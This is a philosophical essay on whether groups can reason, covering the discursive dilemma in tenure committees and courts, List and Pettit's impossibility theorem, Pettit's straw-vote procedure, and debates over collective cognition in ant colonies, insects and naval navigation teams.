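Discussion groups can also check themselves. Ana, Ben and Chloe had agreed to turn over the 4, but dropped the plan when they saw that it conflicted with their aim of finding cards that could break the rule. This meets even Pettit's demanding standard for reasoning. But it happened because Ben asked a question, and the group had no procedure for raising that question if he had stayed silent.

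Whether any step belonged to the exchange rather than to one person depends on what counts as a step. Ana made the inference about the 4, and Chloe made the one about the 7. Chloe might never have considered the 7 without hearing Ana, but once she did, she could complete the argument herself. In this version, the group produced a chain of reasoning that nobody would have produced alone, though each inference in it was one person's.

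In a different version, the group settles one card at a time. Ana persuades the others to drop the 4, and Chloe persuades them to add the 7. By then Chloe has forgotten why the 4 doesn't matter, and Ana has accepted the 7 without quite following the explanation. The group has the right answer and has heard a good reason for every part of it, but no member could defend the whole selection, so the complete argument would exist only in the discussion.

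Researchers could find out how often this happens by separating the members of groups that agreed on A and 7 and asking each person to justify the decision about every card. If a group's members could together justify all four decisions but none could do so alone, the group's answer would rest on an argument that no one person had. The experiments with Paul and Linda came close to this test. The researchers asked people for justifications, but used them to decide whether an individual had understood the problem.

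## Committees that check their own conclusions for consistency

Ana, Ben and Chloe dropped their plan to turn over the 4 because Ben happened to ask what they would learn from it. A committee can have rules that require someone to ask such questions at every meeting. Philosophers are interested in these rules because majority voting can lead a group to contradict itself even when no member does.

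### A candidate whom nobody supports

Szigeti (2014), in *Why Change the Subject?*, describes a university committee deciding whether to give a candidate tenure, a permanent post. Under the guidelines, a candidate should get tenure if and only if their research, teaching and service to the university are all excellent. The committee's three members, whom we can call Dora, Eli and Fay, each think the candidate falls short in a different area.

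| | Excellent research? | Excellent teaching? | Excellent service? | Tenure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Eli | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Fay | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, and all three oppose tenure. But if the committee adopts the majority's answer to every question, it holds that the candidate is excellent in all three areas but should not get tenure, which contradicts the guidelines. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

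The inconsistency arises because a different majority supports each ground, and nobody belongs to all three majorities. A larger committee wouldn't necessarily avoid it. If 99 members divide into three groups of 33 with the same views as Dora, Eli and Fay, each ground passes by 66 votes to 33, but all 99 members vote against tenure.

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed the problem in courts. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) retells their example of a defendant who should get a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or a forced confession. One judge accepts only the evidence complaint, another only the confession complaint, and the third neither. Two of the three judges therefore favour a retrial, but two also reject each ground for it.

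*What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?* (Flanagan, 2017) cites a similar case from the United States Supreme Court in 1949. Five of the nine justices upheld a law about who could sue in federal courts. Three of them relied on one constitutional argument and two on another, but a majority of the court rejected each argument. Justice Felix Frankfurter, who dissented, complained that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result".

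Inconsistent majorities don't always matter. List points out in *Three kinds of collective attitudes* that they are unsurprising in an opinion poll, since the people sampled are not acting as one agent. But a tenure committee has to send the candidate a decision and may have to defend it on appeal. A letter that praised the candidate in all three areas and then refused tenure would be hard to defend.

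### What List and Pettit proved

A different voting rule might seem to be the answer. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), List and Pettit prove that a wide range of rules have the same problem. They consider a group of two or more people who judge at least four connected propositions: P, Q, "P and Q", and the denial of "P and Q". They want the group's judgments to meet three standards, which they assume every member already meets:

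- Completeness: for every proposition on the agenda, the group accepts either the proposition or its denial.
- Consistency: the group never accepts both.
- Deductive closure: the group accepts every proposition on the agenda that follows from what it has already accepted.

They also place three conditions on the rule that turns the members' judgments into the group's:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of members' judgments, as long as each member meets the three standards.
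- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which view.
- Systematicity: the group's answer on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The theorem is that no rule can satisfy all six requirements. To prove this for a group of three, suppose one person accepts both P and Q, another accepts only P, and the third accepts only Q. Then P, Q and "not both" each have two supporters, so anonymity and systematicity require the group to accept all three or none of them. If the group accepts all three, closure makes it accept "P and Q", which contradicts "not both". If it accepts none of them, completeness makes it accept "P and Q", and closure then makes it accept P, which contradicts the assumption that it accepts none of the three.

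For a larger odd number of people, one can add pairs, with one person accepting both P and Q and the other accepting neither. With an even number, the group can split equally over "P and Q", so the rule has to yield either both that proposition and its denial, or neither.

The proof holds however many votes a proposition needs, so it rules out majority voting, two-thirds voting, unanimity and even a rule under which the minority wins, if the group uses the same rule for every proposition and wants to guarantee all three standards. A group can still be consistent if it gives up one of the other requirements, and the proof doesn't show that real groups contradict themselves often.

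List and Pettit admit that systematicity is a demanding condition. It requires the tenure committee to treat the question of tenure the same way as the questions about research, teaching and service, even though the answer on tenure is supposed to depend on the answers to the other three. Other theorists have since proved impossibility results without assuming systematicity.

### Agreement, authority and silence

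A group can avoid inconsistent conclusions if discussion makes its members' views less varied. List found that majority voting gives consistent results for an odd number of people if they can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, everyone who accepts it is to one side of everyone who rejects it. The person in the middle then belongs to every majority, so the group's judgments match that person's and are just as consistent. The tenure committee can't form such a line because the lone dissenter on each ground would have to stand at an end, and there are three dissenters but only two ends.

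A group can also give up anonymity by letting one person make all its judgments, or by letting the chair decide only when the majorities conflict. List and Pettit compare this to a company whose directors have to keep its decisions coherent but may face a shareholder revolt.

A third option is to leave some questions unanswered. If there are k questions, the group can accept an answer only when more than (k − 1)/k of its members support it. Fewer than 1/k of the members then reject each accepted answer, so even if the dissenters are all different people, at least one member supports every accepted answer. That member's answers are consistent, so the group's are too.

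The tenure committee has four questions, so an answer needs more than three quarters of the votes, which in a group of three means all of them. The members agree unanimously only on refusing tenure, so the committee would turn the candidate down without having a view on research, teaching or service, and it could not explain why. A group with such a high threshold could not decide many other questions at all.

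### Deciding by premises or by precedent

The premise-based procedure gives up systematicity instead. The committee votes only on the three grounds, then applies the guidelines to the results. It grants the candidate tenure, even though all three members oppose it. Under the conclusion-based procedure, members vote only on tenure and refuse it. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, Pettit notes that the ideal of democracy through public debate can be read as supporting either procedure.

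Deciding by premises keeps the committee consistent and gives it reasons to offer the candidate. Szigeti notes that this procedure is also more likely to reach the truth in most circumstances, though not all. Suppose each member judges each ground correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others. If the candidate is excellent in everything, the premise-based procedure awards tenure about 48% of the time and the conclusion-based procedure only 27%. If the candidate falls short only in research, the premise-based procedure correctly refuses tenure about 87% of the time and the conclusion-based one about 94%.

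The premise-based procedure also gives members a motive to misreport their views. Fay thinks the candidate's teaching is excellent but wants to prevent tenure. If she votes that the teaching isn't excellent, the committee rejects that premise by two votes to one, and the candidate is denied tenure. Another problem is that the propositions themselves may not determine which of them are premises. The university's guidelines settle this for the tenure committee, but a group without such guidelines might reasonably start from the conclusion and revise its judgment on one of the grounds.

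Groups often face connected questions months apart. List and Pettit imagine a political party that decides in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. Unless it is willing to borrow, its earlier decisions commit it to cuts, whatever most members now think. Pettit argues that this problem also affects groups whose members never agree on their reasons, because their past decisions will eventually bear on a new one. A party that keeps abandoning its earlier decisions will lose credibility with its members and the public.

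A group can avoid contradictions by letting earlier decisions bind later ones, but its answers then depend on the order of the questions. If the tenure committee votes on the three grounds first, it must award tenure. If it votes on tenure first, then research and teaching, it must find the candidate's service inadequate, though two of its three members think it excellent. Whichever question comes last, the committee must give it an answer that most members reject. Whoever sets the agenda could therefore decide whether the candidate gets tenure.

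### The straw vote

In a paper on reasoning and group agency, Pettit (2007) proposes a procedure that lets a group reopen any of its judgments that conflict. The group takes a majority vote on each question and records the result as provisional. After each new vote, the members check whether the result is consistent with the record. If it isn't, they identify the judgments that conflict, vote on which one to reconsider, and then vote on that question again.

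If the new vote reverses the old judgment, the group adopts the change. Otherwise the members return to the list of conflicting judgments and try again. If they make no progress, they try to keep the conflict from affecting other decisions. As a last resort they give up on the question, or even disband.

Suppose Dora, Eli and Fay follow this procedure. They record that the candidate's research, teaching and service are excellent, then vote unanimously against tenure. They check these four judgments and find that they are inconsistent under the guidelines. Fay mentions that the candidate missed most meetings of a panel listed in the application, and the committee votes to reconsider service. Dora, who hadn't known about the meetings, changes her mind. The committee now finds, by two votes to one, that the candidate's service is not excellent, so it can refuse tenure without contradicting its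 findings.

They could have reconsidered tenure instead. Another vote would probably have the same result if each member again asked whether the candidate deserved tenure. To change the result, at least two of them would have to ask what the committee should decide, given what it has already accepted. Pettit describes this as being willing to "hear the call of the group".

The vote on what to reconsider can also fail because, as Flanagan points out, majority preferences among three or more options may run in a circle. Suppose each member would most like to reconsider the area where they disagree with the others. Dora ranks research first, then teaching, then service. Eli ranks teaching first, then service, then research. Fay ranks service first, then research, then teaching. Majorities then prefer research to teaching, teaching to service, and service to research. The committee has found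 its contradiction, but the majority preferences don't settle which area to reconsider first.

Flanagan also says people do not generally rely on straw votes when they say what a group intends. When the majorities on a court conflict, for example, the judges do not vote again on which one to revise. Pettit's proposal therefore describes something a committee could do, but is not evidence that most committees do it.

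### Pettit's claim that the committee reasons

In the 2007 paper, Pettit concludes that a group that follows the straw-vote procedure is a reasoning subject like an individual person, because it examines how its own propositions are related. In *Groups with minds of their own making*, Townsend explains that the procedure makes this possible by letting members know how each vote has gone. They can then form beliefs about the group's propositions, such as that these four conflict, and those beliefs can lead the group to change its position.

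A committee that only decides by premises doesn't need to check its conclusions for consistency. A clerk could count the votes on each ground and apply the guidelines without anyone considering whether the results were consistent. The committee would be rational in the way Pettit's cylinder-moving robot is. An ant colony that ignores a decoy is rational in the same way, but in Ismael's terms it only organises itself.

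Townsend questions Pettit's model of a person, not whether groups can fit it. Pettit treats making up one's mind as regulating one's own attitudes, for example by checking whether two beliefs are consistent and adjusting them if they aren't. Townsend argues that this doesn't adequately describe how people understand themselves from the inside. The tenure case suggests why someone might object. A member who looks for the judgment that the committee could most easily drop is managing its record instead of thinking about how good the candidate's service was. Pettit would presumably answer that members need to do both, because the committee has to respect the evidence as well as remove the inconsistency.

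### Szigeti's case that only individuals reason

Szigeti agrees with Pettit that a group can hold a belief that none of its members holds, and that its beliefs can be irrational even when every member is rational. But in Szigeti's view the group itself never does anything about its irrationality, because only its members can.

Part of the argument is that we can explain what happens without a reasoning group. When Dora reconsiders the candidate's service because the committee's record is inconsistent, she has a reason she wouldn't have if she weren't on the committee. Szigeti calls this a group-regarding reason and contrasts it with self-regarding reasons, which concern a person's private aims. Dora's reason is still her own even though it depends on the committee, just as my reason to lift one end of a stretcher is still mine even though it depends on someone else lifting the other end.

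Szigeti also argues that the idea of a group acting on its own reasons is incoherent:

1. Reasons of this kind guide action.
2. Only individuals act.
3. These reasons therefore guide the actions of individuals.
4. A reason for a group must therefore also be a reason for some individual.

Pettit accepts the second step, writing that "[w]hatever a group agent does is done by individual agents". The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen, who also defends group reasoning, says that a committee deciding by premises can have reasons to accept a candidate that are not reasons for any individual. Szigeti replies that it is then hard to see how those reasons could lead anyone to act.

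Tollefsen holds that a group shows its agency by choosing a procedure that will keep its conclusions consistent. But a university administrator could impose the same procedure, and then an individual would have made the choice. If the members vote for the procedure, and the group's rationality depends on using the right procedure, then that vote also needed the right procedure, which the members would have had to choose in an earlier vote, and so on. Szigeti concludes that no procedure can turn the members into a single reasoner.

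The argument also bears on who is to blame when a committee does harm. The tenure committee might find its contradiction and take a straw vote, but if nobody will change their mind, the candidate could suffer as a result. Szigeti thinks we should then blame the members, equally or according to how good their reasons for refusing were, because blaming the committee as something over and above them would let them evade responsibility. Pettit sees a danger in blaming only the members, because people could set up a company to do something bad in such a way that none of them was fully responsible. Szigeti would hold the people who set it up responsible.

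Even if groups don't reason, rational members can produce an irrational group. Szigeti's explanation is that each member may have consistent views but fail to consider how they will combine with everyone else's. Sometimes we can blame the members for this failure, but at other times no one is to blame because nobody could have been expected to foresee the problem.

The four-step argument works well against Tollefsen's claim, but it doesn't show that groups have no reasons. Its conclusion is that every reason for a group is *also* a reason for an individual. The need to remove the contradiction could be both Dora's reason and the committee's.

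Szigeti defines reasoning as aiming to keep the reasoner's own beliefs and similar states rational, which creates another difficulty. Dora, Eli and Fay each had consistent beliefs, and only the committee's judgments were inconsistent. By this definition, the repair looks more like reasoning by the committee than by any of its members.

Szigeti could answer by broadening the definition of reasoning to include removing contradictions that were never among the reasoner's own beliefs. An editor who removes a contradiction from someone else's manuscript is reasoning in this sense, and nobody thinks that the manuscript reasons. The comparison is good, but it omits that the members follow the committee's own rules when they look for the contradiction, and that the corrected record determines what the committee does next.

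### Flanagan on how we know what a group intends

Flanagan instead criticises the step from the impossibility theorems to the claim that groups have minds irreducible to their members' attitudes. In a later book, *Group Agency*, List and Pettit argue that no simple rule can guarantee that a group's attitudes are rational. Groups that act as agents do have rational attitudes, they say, so those attitudes cannot always follow from the members' attitudes by a rule such as majority voting.

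According to Flanagan, this argument relies on the unstated assumption that we can discover what a group intends without using such a rule. We can discover a person's intentions without knowing anything about her neurons, because she can tell us what they are. A prime minister can also tell her spokesman, who passes her intentions on. But a committee can tell its spokesperson something only through its members, so finding out what it intends requires knowing how they voted and which rule turns their votes into a decision.

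If every group intention we can identify comes from a rule, and no such rule guarantees rationality, then some group intentions are not fully rational. In support, Flanagan notes that people accept that a court has decided a case even when its majorities' published reasons conflict with the decision. People still expect a group to avoid circular preferences, so Flanagan suggests that groups meet a lower standard of rationality than individuals. The straw vote doesn't change this, because in the version List and Pettit describe it is also a rule, and the vote on what to revise can go round in circles.

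A defender of Pettit can accept that outsiders need a rule to identify a committee's decision and still argue that the members' original judgments don't settle what that decision will be. Two committees might start with exactly the votes in the table and follow the same straw-vote procedure, yet one might give up its judgment about service and the other its judgment about research. In each case a rule connects the final votes to the decision, but which judgment the committee gave up depended on what its members said and thought after they found the conflict.

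A group could still reason even if its judgments were reducible to votes and rules, just as a person's reasoning may consist entirely of what neurons do. Courts are a harder problem for Pettit's claim that groups reason. If a court can make a decision while its reasons conflict, then attributing decisions to a group doesn't show that it checks them for consistency, and Pettit's claim applies only to groups with the right procedures. In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) raises a broader objection to List and Pettit's view by challenging their case that group agents are real.

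### Records, rules and attentive members

The tenure committee passes the pooling test under any procedure that combines its members' votes, but some procedures pool more information than others. Voting separately on each ground for tenure records that Dora objects only to the research and Eli only to the teaching, while a single vote on tenure discards this information.

The committee's record does well on the model test. A university could use the finding about teaching to choose the winner of a teaching prize, a purpose the committee never considered. Like the marked position on a ship's map, the record also shows the committee's own position, and a newcomer could use it after Dora, Eli and Fay had left. But it contains only what someone decided to write down. If the minutes gave the result for each ground without the arguments, a later committee would know which findings to be consistent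 with but not how strong the evidence for them was.

Transfer is harder to assess. The instruction to look for contradictions applies to any subject, but so does Galton's arithmetic, and the instruction needs no more understanding. To see that a particular set of judgments conflicts, someone has to grasp abstract relations such as "all of these together require that". To test how much of this ability belongs to the group, researchers could train committees on cases like tenure, where a candidate must meet every condition. They could then replace the members, keep the records and rules, and see whether any of the skill remained when the new members faced cases like the retrial, where one ground is enough.

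The straw vote was designed to meet the self-check test, and the committee passes when the procedure succeeds. Its members have to recognise that the committee's judgments conflict and choose a revision for that reason. Honeybees' stop signals and merchants' trades can also remove a conflict, but neither depends on anyone recognising an inconsistency.

Committees can do this only because they have a record of past decisions, a rule that requires the check, and members who care about the committee's position as well as their own. Without the record, a committee might not notice that today's decision conflicts with one from last year. Without the rule, the check would depend on someone like Ben, or the treasurer who happened to spot two contradictory motions. In Szigeti's example, the committee has the record and the rule, and has found the contradiction, but the contradiction remains because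 the members all refuse to revise.

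## Whether the group reasons or only its members do

When a committee repairs a contradiction, Szigeti attributes all the reasoning to its members. This is possible because people can reason, but nobody could attribute a brain's reasoning to its individual neurons. Defenders of group minds often start from this difference, which seems to help most in arguing that ant colonies reason, because ants also look too simple to reason themselves.

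### The argument from the brain

A brain can follow an argument even though none of its neurons can, so a whole can reason when none of its parts do. The simplicity of individual ants therefore does not rule out reasoning by the colony.

This is a sound answer to a common objection, but it doesn't show that colonies reason. Colonies, like brains, consist of many simple parts that influence one another. So do livers, whose cells exchange chemical signals, and livers don't reason. The way neurons are organised must make the difference, and the argument leaves open whether colonies have the right organisation.

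The best-known picture of a reasoning colony is Aunt Hillary, an ant colony in Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). In one of the book's dialogues, her friend the anteater describes how they converse in writing. He draws trails in the damp ground with a stick, the ants change their own trails in response, and he reads the result. No ant understands the conversation. The ants form teams, the teams form larger teams, and patterns at the highest level work as Aunt Hillary's concepts. The same ants once made up a colony with a different personality, which was lost when a storm scattered them and they regrouped in a new arrangement.

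The story shows how a mind could depend on the arrangement of its parts rather than on what any of them understands. But Hofstadter stipulates that Aunt Hillary has the organisation a mind needs. Real ants' trails lead to food, and nobody has found trails that work as concepts.

### Wiring, stability and memory

Models of swarms and of simple choices in the brain share some equations, but reasoning also requires a system to store information and combine it in many ways. Brains do much of this through stable connections. A neuron stays connected to roughly the same neurons, and each connection can change depending on how the two neurons have been active together.

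John Hopfield showed in 1982 how such connections can store a memory. Suppose a network has five units, each either on (+1) or off (−1), and the pattern to remember is + + − − +. The connection between two units is +1 if they are in the same state in this pattern and −1 if they are in different states. Now start the network with the last unit wrong, as + + − − −. Each unit multiplies the state of every other unit by the connection between them, adds up the results and takes the sign of the total. For the last unit, the total is

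(+1)(+1) + (+1)(+1) + (−1)(−1) + (−1)(−1) = 4

so it switches back on. The totals for the other four units match the states they are already in, so the network has recovered the whole pattern.

This works only because each unit keeps the same partners. If the units kept moving around and responded in the same way to any unit they met, they could preserve how many were on but not which ones. Five units could then preserve one of six counts instead of one of 32 patterns, and 100 units could preserve one of 101 counts instead of one of about 10³⁰ patterns.

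Ants are more like the units that move around. In a laboratory nest, almost every ant eventually meets almost every other, and with few exceptions ants don't seem to recognise one another as individuals. *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap* concludes that if swarm members really were simple, a swarm could be no more than a "pale shadow" of a neural circuit, because the connections between its members are temporary, anonymous and noisy.

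But a colony can store more than a count. Young workers tend to stay deep in the nest and older ones near the entrance, so some ants meet far more often than others. Trails and tunnels keep information in particular places, and individual ants have their own memories. Unlike a brain, a colony seems to keep most of its information in its surroundings or inside its members, and much less in lasting connections between members.

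Some colonies also resemble neurons in how they respond to repeated input. When a desert ant finds food, it returns to the nest and tries to rouse the others by running into them. The other ants become less inclined to leave over time, so the effect of a few chance contacts soon fades. A persistent forager can make enough contacts in a short time to send many ants out. Similarly, a neuron fires when it receives enough input before the effect of earlier input has faded. This threshold lets the colony ignore noise, but having a threshold is not the same as having a memory that the colony could use in reasoning.

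*Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups* accepts that psychological terms apply literally to individual ants but warns against applying them uncritically to an ant trail. A trail is a single structure that channels information, and the paper argues that a social level of cognition would require at least two such structures that sustain each other. Two may not be the right number, but it is reasonable to require more than one feedback loop.

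### What a single insect can do

The argument from the brain relies on ants being like neurons, but an ant can find food and carry it home alone. A neuron does not live independently of the brain, and its individual activity is not a small version of what the brain does. Insects had capable brains long before any lived in colonies, so evolution could build colony behaviour from abilities individuals already had.

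Groups differ in how much their abilities depend on those of their members. Theiner's *Collaboration, Exploitation, and Distributed Animal Cognition* compares honeybees with golden shiners, small fish that prefer dark water. A single shiner does little better than chance at staying in the dark. It swims more slowly where the water is darker but cannot sense which direction is darker. Shiners also stay close together, so when those on one side of a shoal reach a dark patch and slow down, the rest swing round towards them, as a row of marchers would if one end slowed. Larger shoals follow the dark more accurately. The shoal does something that none of its members can do, whereas a single honeybee scout can already judge nest sites, and the swarm pools many such judgments.

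Chittka and Rossi, in *Social cognition in insects*, describe paper wasps that recognise one another's faces. A wasp that watches two others fight is later less aggressive towards the one that fought more aggressively. Bumblebees can learn to use simple tools by watching other bees.

Elizabeth Tibbetts and her colleagues tested whether paper wasps could work out a relation they had not been shown. They trained wasps on pairs of colours in which one colour marked a safe area and the other an area with an electric shock. A was safe when paired with B, B when paired with C, C when paired with D, and D when paired with E. B and D had therefore each been safe in one pairing and dangerous in another, but when the researchers offered them together for the first time, the wasps preferred B and seemed to have put the colours in order.

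Chittka and Rossi note that other explanations are possible. One is that a wasp mainly learned to approach A, which was always safe, and to avoid E, which was always dangerous. It could then get the first and last pairs right while learning little about avoiding B or approaching D. B would end up more attractive than D without the wasp having put A to E in order. Even so, this result from individual wasps is closer to the transfer test than anything experimenters have found in a colony.

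Chittka and Rossi conclude that biologists can no longer hold that complex colony behaviour emerges only from simple, hardwired routines. This is well supported as a general claim about social insects, but colonies may not use their members' best abilities in every task. Simulated ants that follow very simple rules reproduce much of how real ants carry a load, and nothing suggests that an ant at a forked bridge ranks the branches.

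If ants and bees are cleverer than neurons, a colony can draw on more capable parts than a brain can. But its success is then weaker evidence that the colony itself thinks, because its members could be doing more of the thinking, as in a human group.

### A navigation team at work

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied teams that navigate large naval ships, real counterparts of the crew in Ismael's example. *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins 1995) treats such a team as a single cognitive and computational system, which computes by passing representations from one medium to another, such as from an instrument to a spoken number and then to a line on a chart.

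One person usually navigates a ship, but near a port the work can be too much for one person, and a team takes over. Seifert and Hutchins explain in *Learning from Error* how the team finds the ship's position. Observers point telescopic sights at landmarks and read each landmark's direction, or bearing, as a three-digit number. A plotter draws each bearing on the chart as a line through the landmark, and the ship should be somewhere on that line.

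Two lines are enough to fix a position, but the team always uses three. The three lines normally form a small triangle, and a wrong bearing makes the triangle bigger. An error of three degrees in the bearing of a landmark two nautical miles away moves the line by nearly 200 metres. With only two lines, the plotter would have no warning of the error, because the wrong line would still cross the other.

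Seifert and Hutchins found that the teams made surprisingly many errors but caught and corrected virtually all of them. One reason is that sailors start by collecting readings and later move on to the jobs that process them, so a person who receives a wrong number has usually done the job that produced it and can guess what went wrong. On some ships, an evaluator does none of the calculations and only watches for mistakes.

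The team can also reorganise itself. Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, describes a ship that lost an important navigational instrument while entering a harbour. After a rather chaotic search, the team settled into a new way of working. Some of it came from conscious thought, but the new division of mental labour arose as each person adapted to what seemed needed at the moment. Hutchins argues that the organisation discovered the solution before any of its members did.

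### The case for group cognition

Theiner, Allen and Goldstone (2010), in *Recognizing group cognition*, argue that groups can have cognitive abilities of their own. They look at particular abilities that psychologists already study in individuals, such as memory and problem-solving, and avoid defining cognition in general. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig (2015), in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, sets out their case in detail before attacking it. He says it relies on a "social parity principle": when a group does something that we would call a cognitive process if it happened in someone's head, the group is performing that process.

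In one of their example experiments, 106 people in 18 groups played a number game over the internet. A computer chose a number between 51 and 100. Each member of a group entered a number from 0 to 50, trying to make the group's total match the computer's number. After each round, the members learned how far off the total was or, in another version, only whether it was too high or too low.

Suppose three people's numbers add up to 15 too little. If all of them add 15, the total will be 30 too high. If one adds 15 and the others keep their numbers, the total will be right. Over repeated games, some players came to react strongly to the feedback and others hardly at all, and groups whose members differed more in this way improved more. Theiner and colleagues regard such abilities as emergent because they depend on how the group is organised and are not just the sum of what its members can do.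 They add that anyone who rules out group cognition in advance has to explain why cognition should be confined to individuals.

On the stricter view in Huebner's *Macrocognition* (2013), genuine cognition requires flexible, goal-directed behaviour that comes from integrated systems of representations. Many groups will fail this test, but a navigation team seems to pass, because its members do specialised jobs with representations and combine the results to guide the ship. An ant trail is a poorer fit because it isn't clear that it represents anything.

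Meeting Huebner's condition does not make a group a reasoner. Huebner thinks there are many kinds of collective mind, some more like a honeybee's or a cat's than a person's, and doubts that groups can be believers in the fullest sense.

### Who lifts the piano?

Ludwig accepts that a group could in principle have a mind of its own, but he disputes that groups like these actually do. He defines a cognitive process as one involving states that represent something in their own right, not just because an observer gives them a meaning. A tree's rings carry information about its age, for example, but the tree doesn't represent its age.

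His central example is four people lifting a piano that none of them could lift alone. It is true that the group lifted it, but there was no fifth lifter with enormous muscles. Ludwig makes the point with two ways of reading "We lifted the piano":

(Each x of us)(∃e)(x is an agent of e, and e is a lifting of the piano)

(∃e)(Each x of us)(x is an agent of e, and e is a lifting of the piano)

The symbol ∃e means "there is an event e". On the first reading, each person lifted the piano separately. On the second, there was one lifting and each person contributed to it. Neither reading involves any agent except the people. "We solved the puzzle" works the same way, so it can be true without the group being an additional thinker, even if no member could have solved the puzzle alone.

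Ludwig then presents a dilemma for the social parity principle. If two processes count as the same whenever they turn the same inputs into the same outputs, the principle ignores what happens in between, which matters to whether something is thinking. A machine that looked up a stored answer to every possible question would give the right outputs without working anything out. If what happens in between also counts, we have to know whether the group's process is cognitive before we can apply the principle, and imagining the process inside a head doesn't help us decide.

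He is even harsher about cases that resemble ant trails. People who cross a lawn tend to follow paths that others have worn, and these paths can come close to forming the shortest network that connects all their destinations. If three buildings stand 100 metres apart at the corners of a triangle, direct paths between them total 300 metres, while three paths that meet in the middle total about 173. Theiner and colleagues say the walkers are solving a hard problem that none of them knows about.

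Ludwig replies that no one has solved a problem, because no one was trying to. Someone who stumbles on buried treasure during a walk has not solved the problem of how to pay their mortgage. And whatever network the walkers produced, one could make up a problem that it solved. The choice of problem is less arbitrary for ants, since colonies that found food efficiently would have left more descendants. But Ludwig thinks this kind of evolutionary explanation removes the need to suppose that anything in the colony represents a goal.

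This is a strong objection to treating how well ants' trails work as evidence that ants reason. It is less convincing as a rule for what counts as solving a problem, since biologists often use that phrase to mean success alone.

### An answer to Ludwig

Ludwig also argues that group cognition would explain nothing further, because the members' skills and interactions already explain what the group does. But a navigator's neurons also explain what she does, and she still has beliefs. Ludwig could answer that neurons have no beliefs, so an account that left out the navigator's beliefs would contain none at all. An account of a team that left out group beliefs would still contain the members' beliefs and goals. This difference makes it harder to argue that a human team thinks than that an imaginary ant colony like Aunt Hillary does.

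A better answer compares the team to someone navigating alone, who takes three bearings, draws the lines, sees that the triangle is too big and looks for the mistake. The team goes through much the same steps in the same order, so we don't have to ignore the process in between or imagine anything strange happening in a head. The steps look like reasoning, since the team rejects a bearing because it conflicts with the others. Ludwig allows that we could recognise a process as cognitive without imagining it in a head if it were a sequence of representational states that followed the norms of reasoning. The team's work seems to be such a sequence, but that doesn't settle whose reasoning it is.

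Ludwig would say that the reasoning belongs to several people. He compares a solution that no member fully represents to a house design drawn on separate blueprints for each floor, which is complete without a further blueprint that contains all of it. At least one step in the navigation team's reasoning takes place in one person's mind. Someone notices that the triangle is too large, usually the plotter, who can see all three lines.

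The case of the ship that lost its instrument also doesn't settle whether the group itself reasons. If the new division of labour arose before anyone had represented it, the team found a good arrangement much as ants find a good path. This adaptation is impressive, but it isn't evidence that the team reached a conclusion from premises.

A judgment that belongs to the group and to none of its members would be better evidence. Pettit's committee can have one, and a navigation team might too. Suppose the plotter and the evaluator both suspect the latest position is wrong, but for different reasons, and neither mentions it. The officer in charge hasn't looked at the chart and follows the team's recommended course. The team is now steering the ship by a position that nobody believes. If the team's procedure later exposed the conflict and corrected the chart, we would have some reason to attribute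 both the mistake and the correction to the team. Ludwig could still say that marks on a chart mean something only because people read them. That disagreement seems to be about what representation is, and more observations of ships would not resolve it.

### What people mean by "intelligence"

Some of the disagreement about colonies is only about words. The biologist Michael Levin and others use "intelligence" for problem-solving at every biological scale. *Collective intelligence* uses the psychologist William James's definition of intelligence, a degree of ability to reach the same goal by different means, and extends it to groups of all kinds. James contrasted iron filings, which stay pressed against a card placed between them and a magnet, with Romeo, who finds a way over or around a wall that separates him from Juliet.

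This usage suggests that we can test almost anything by blocking its usual route to a goal and seeing whether it finds another. A slime mould that escapes from a U-shaped trap does better than the filings, and biologists can make the same comparison with cells and colonies. But a dammed river also reaches the sea by another route, so we need some independent reason to say that a system has a goal. The definition also doesn't distinguish a group that finds a new route by inference from one that slides along a wall until it reaches a gap.

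Chittka and Rossi use "cognition" much more narrowly, for processes of knowing and thinking that can produce new information by combining what an animal learned on separate occasions. They distinguish it from simple association and from "swarm intelligence", which they define as a by-product of hardwired interactions. These definitions separate a wasp that recognises a rival from a shoal that drifts into the shade, but they leave it unclear how to classify groups whose interactions change with experience, such as the ant colonies that learned to give more weight to a nest's entrance.

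Traniello and Avarguès-Weber (2023), in *Individual and collective cognition in social insects*, trace how labels for group intelligence spread to insects from other fields. "Swarm intelligence" came from work on robots in 1989, and an early use of "distributed intelligence", in 1971, was about computer terminals. They recommend dropping both terms for insects but keeping "collective intelligence", which they define as a group's ability to process information together and so complete tasks more efficiently and accurately than any member.

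On that definition, the same colony can be collectively intelligent when two nests are nearly alike but not when one is obviously better, because lone ants then outperform the colony. Traniello and Avarguès-Weber also allow "collective cognition" as a synonym, which is hard to reconcile with their own advice that biologists should treat the claim that a behaviour is cognitive as a hypothesis until they have tested it directly.

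*The 2025 motile active matter roadmap* argues that extending "cognition" to groups is more than a change of wording, because groups and brains facing similar problems often behave similarly. It also questions the assumption that swarm members are simple, since ants, fish and birds could use their individual abilities to improve what the group does. Both points are good reasons to study brains and groups together. Friedman and Søvik (2019) discussed the separate question of whether a colony could be conscious.

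If two biologists watch a colony choose a nest and disagree about whether to call the choice cognition, but expect the same result from every further experiment, they disagree only about the word.
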